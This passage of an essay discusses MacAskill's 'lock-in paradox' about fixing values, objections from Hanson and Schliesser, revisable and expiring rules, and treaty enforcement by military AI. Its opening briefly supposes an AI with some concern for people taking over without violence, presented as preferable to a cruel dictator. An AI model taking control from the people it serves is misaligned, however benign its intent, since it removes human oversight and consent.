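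This position is sensible, but it treats the US–China question as a weaker case of the same kind, so it can't justify ignoring that question. It also depends on which AI systems and humans she has in mind. MacAskill suggests that an AI with some concern for us might take over without violence and leave people a flourishing society on Earth. Many would prefer that to a human dictator who tortured his enemies.

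### The lock-in paradox

Uncertainty about which values are best is a reason to avoid locking in any of them, but MacAskill doubts that we can do so by leaving things alone, because the ideologies that produced the most military power would eventually suppress the rest. In a passage of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says we have to fix some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He suggests protecting free speech and stopping any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

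Such rules could also make the arrival of AGI safer. If every government knew that nobody could lock in their values permanently, none would need to build AGI first, and they would have less reason to skimp on precautions.

The paradox isn't a contradiction, because a strict rule about procedure can leave the outcome open. A debating club can require that everyone gets to speak without deciding who wins, and the US Constitution likewise fixes mostly procedure. But a rule that keeps debate open isn't neutral. A devout community that wants its children never to meet unbelievers wouldn't get its way under MacAskill's rules, however politely everyone else treated it. Stein points out that openness is itself a controversial value, which later generations may come to regret, though he still thinks it is the most prudent choice.

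In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without its consent. He thinks real tolerance has to include closed-minded people, and predicts that many of them will find MacAskill's aims repugnant and resist. If so, an arrangement meant to keep the peace between moral views could cause conflict between them. Although future people can't consent to anything we do, including doing nothing, a treaty that most living people had accepted would be harder to object to.

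### Past mistakes and revisable rules

The best reason to keep rules revisable is that earlier generations were confident in terrible beliefs. The drafters of the US Constitution barred any amendment that would end the slave trade before 1808. That protection expired, so Congress could ban the import of enslaved people from the first day of that year. If a machine had enforced the clause permanently, the trade might still be legal. Schliesser argues from the role of conquest in past value lock-ins that decent people should be wary of creating new ones.

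Later generations can also abandon good rules. Suppose a society reviews a rule every 20 years. At each review, it has a 20% chance of replacing a bad rule with a good one, and a 5% chance of replacing a good rule with a bad one. In the long run, it will have a good rule 80% of the time (0.20/(0.20 + 0.05)). If its founders were 70% sure of their original rule, they would do better to leave it open to review than to make it permanent. But if the two kinds of replacement were equally likely, the society would have a good rule only half the time in the long run, and the founders would do better to make theirs permanent.

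The surer we are of a rule, the better later judgment has to be to justify leaving the rule open to revision. If we are 99% sure that governments shouldn't kill people for criticising them, a review would have to be 99 times as likely to correct the rule if it is wrong as to overturn it if it is right. A ban on killing critics also makes later reviews better, because people can point out errors without risking their lives. Rules of this kind are the strongest candidates for permanence, much stronger than a particular economic system or religion.

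For everything else, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. If AI had made change much faster, the limit could be a certain amount of computation instead. Governments did something similar with Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. They set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

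MacAskill notes that expiry dates might lead people to spend huge resources fighting for influence at each renewal. Jefferson's argument also assumes that the people who made a law will die. If they stop ageing, they might claim that the earth still belongs to them. MacAskill suspects that we should then treat a person's distant future self as a different person, though an immortal ruler could easily disagree.

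### Hanson's warning about the guardians

Enforcing all this would require a body that could stop any country from dominating the world. That body would have to be stronger than every country, so it could impose its own values, which is the danger Hanson warned of. He suspects that many people want to regulate competition between values because they believe they already know the best ones and fear that those would lose. He also doubts that careful deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he expects little from centuries of organised reflection.

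MacAskill saw part of the danger. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he cites the founding of a world government as an event that could cause value lock-in. He has more recently proposed dividing power, for example between several companies in the leading country or between several democratic allies. Dividing power makes it less likely that those who hold it will become tyrannical, but they may also act too slowly or disagree too much to stop someone else from becoming a tyrant.

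AI might help with enforcement. If two countries built their military AI systems to obey a treaty, the treaty could have an expiry date that neither government was able to cancel. The systems would have to be far more reliable than today's, and each country would have to be able to check the other's.

Hanson would rather let competition continue, because he expects values to converge more slowly that way. That was a reasonable guess while no competitor could pull far ahead of the others. If a small lead in AI can quickly become decisive, competition could end within a few years, with no guardian to restrain the winner.
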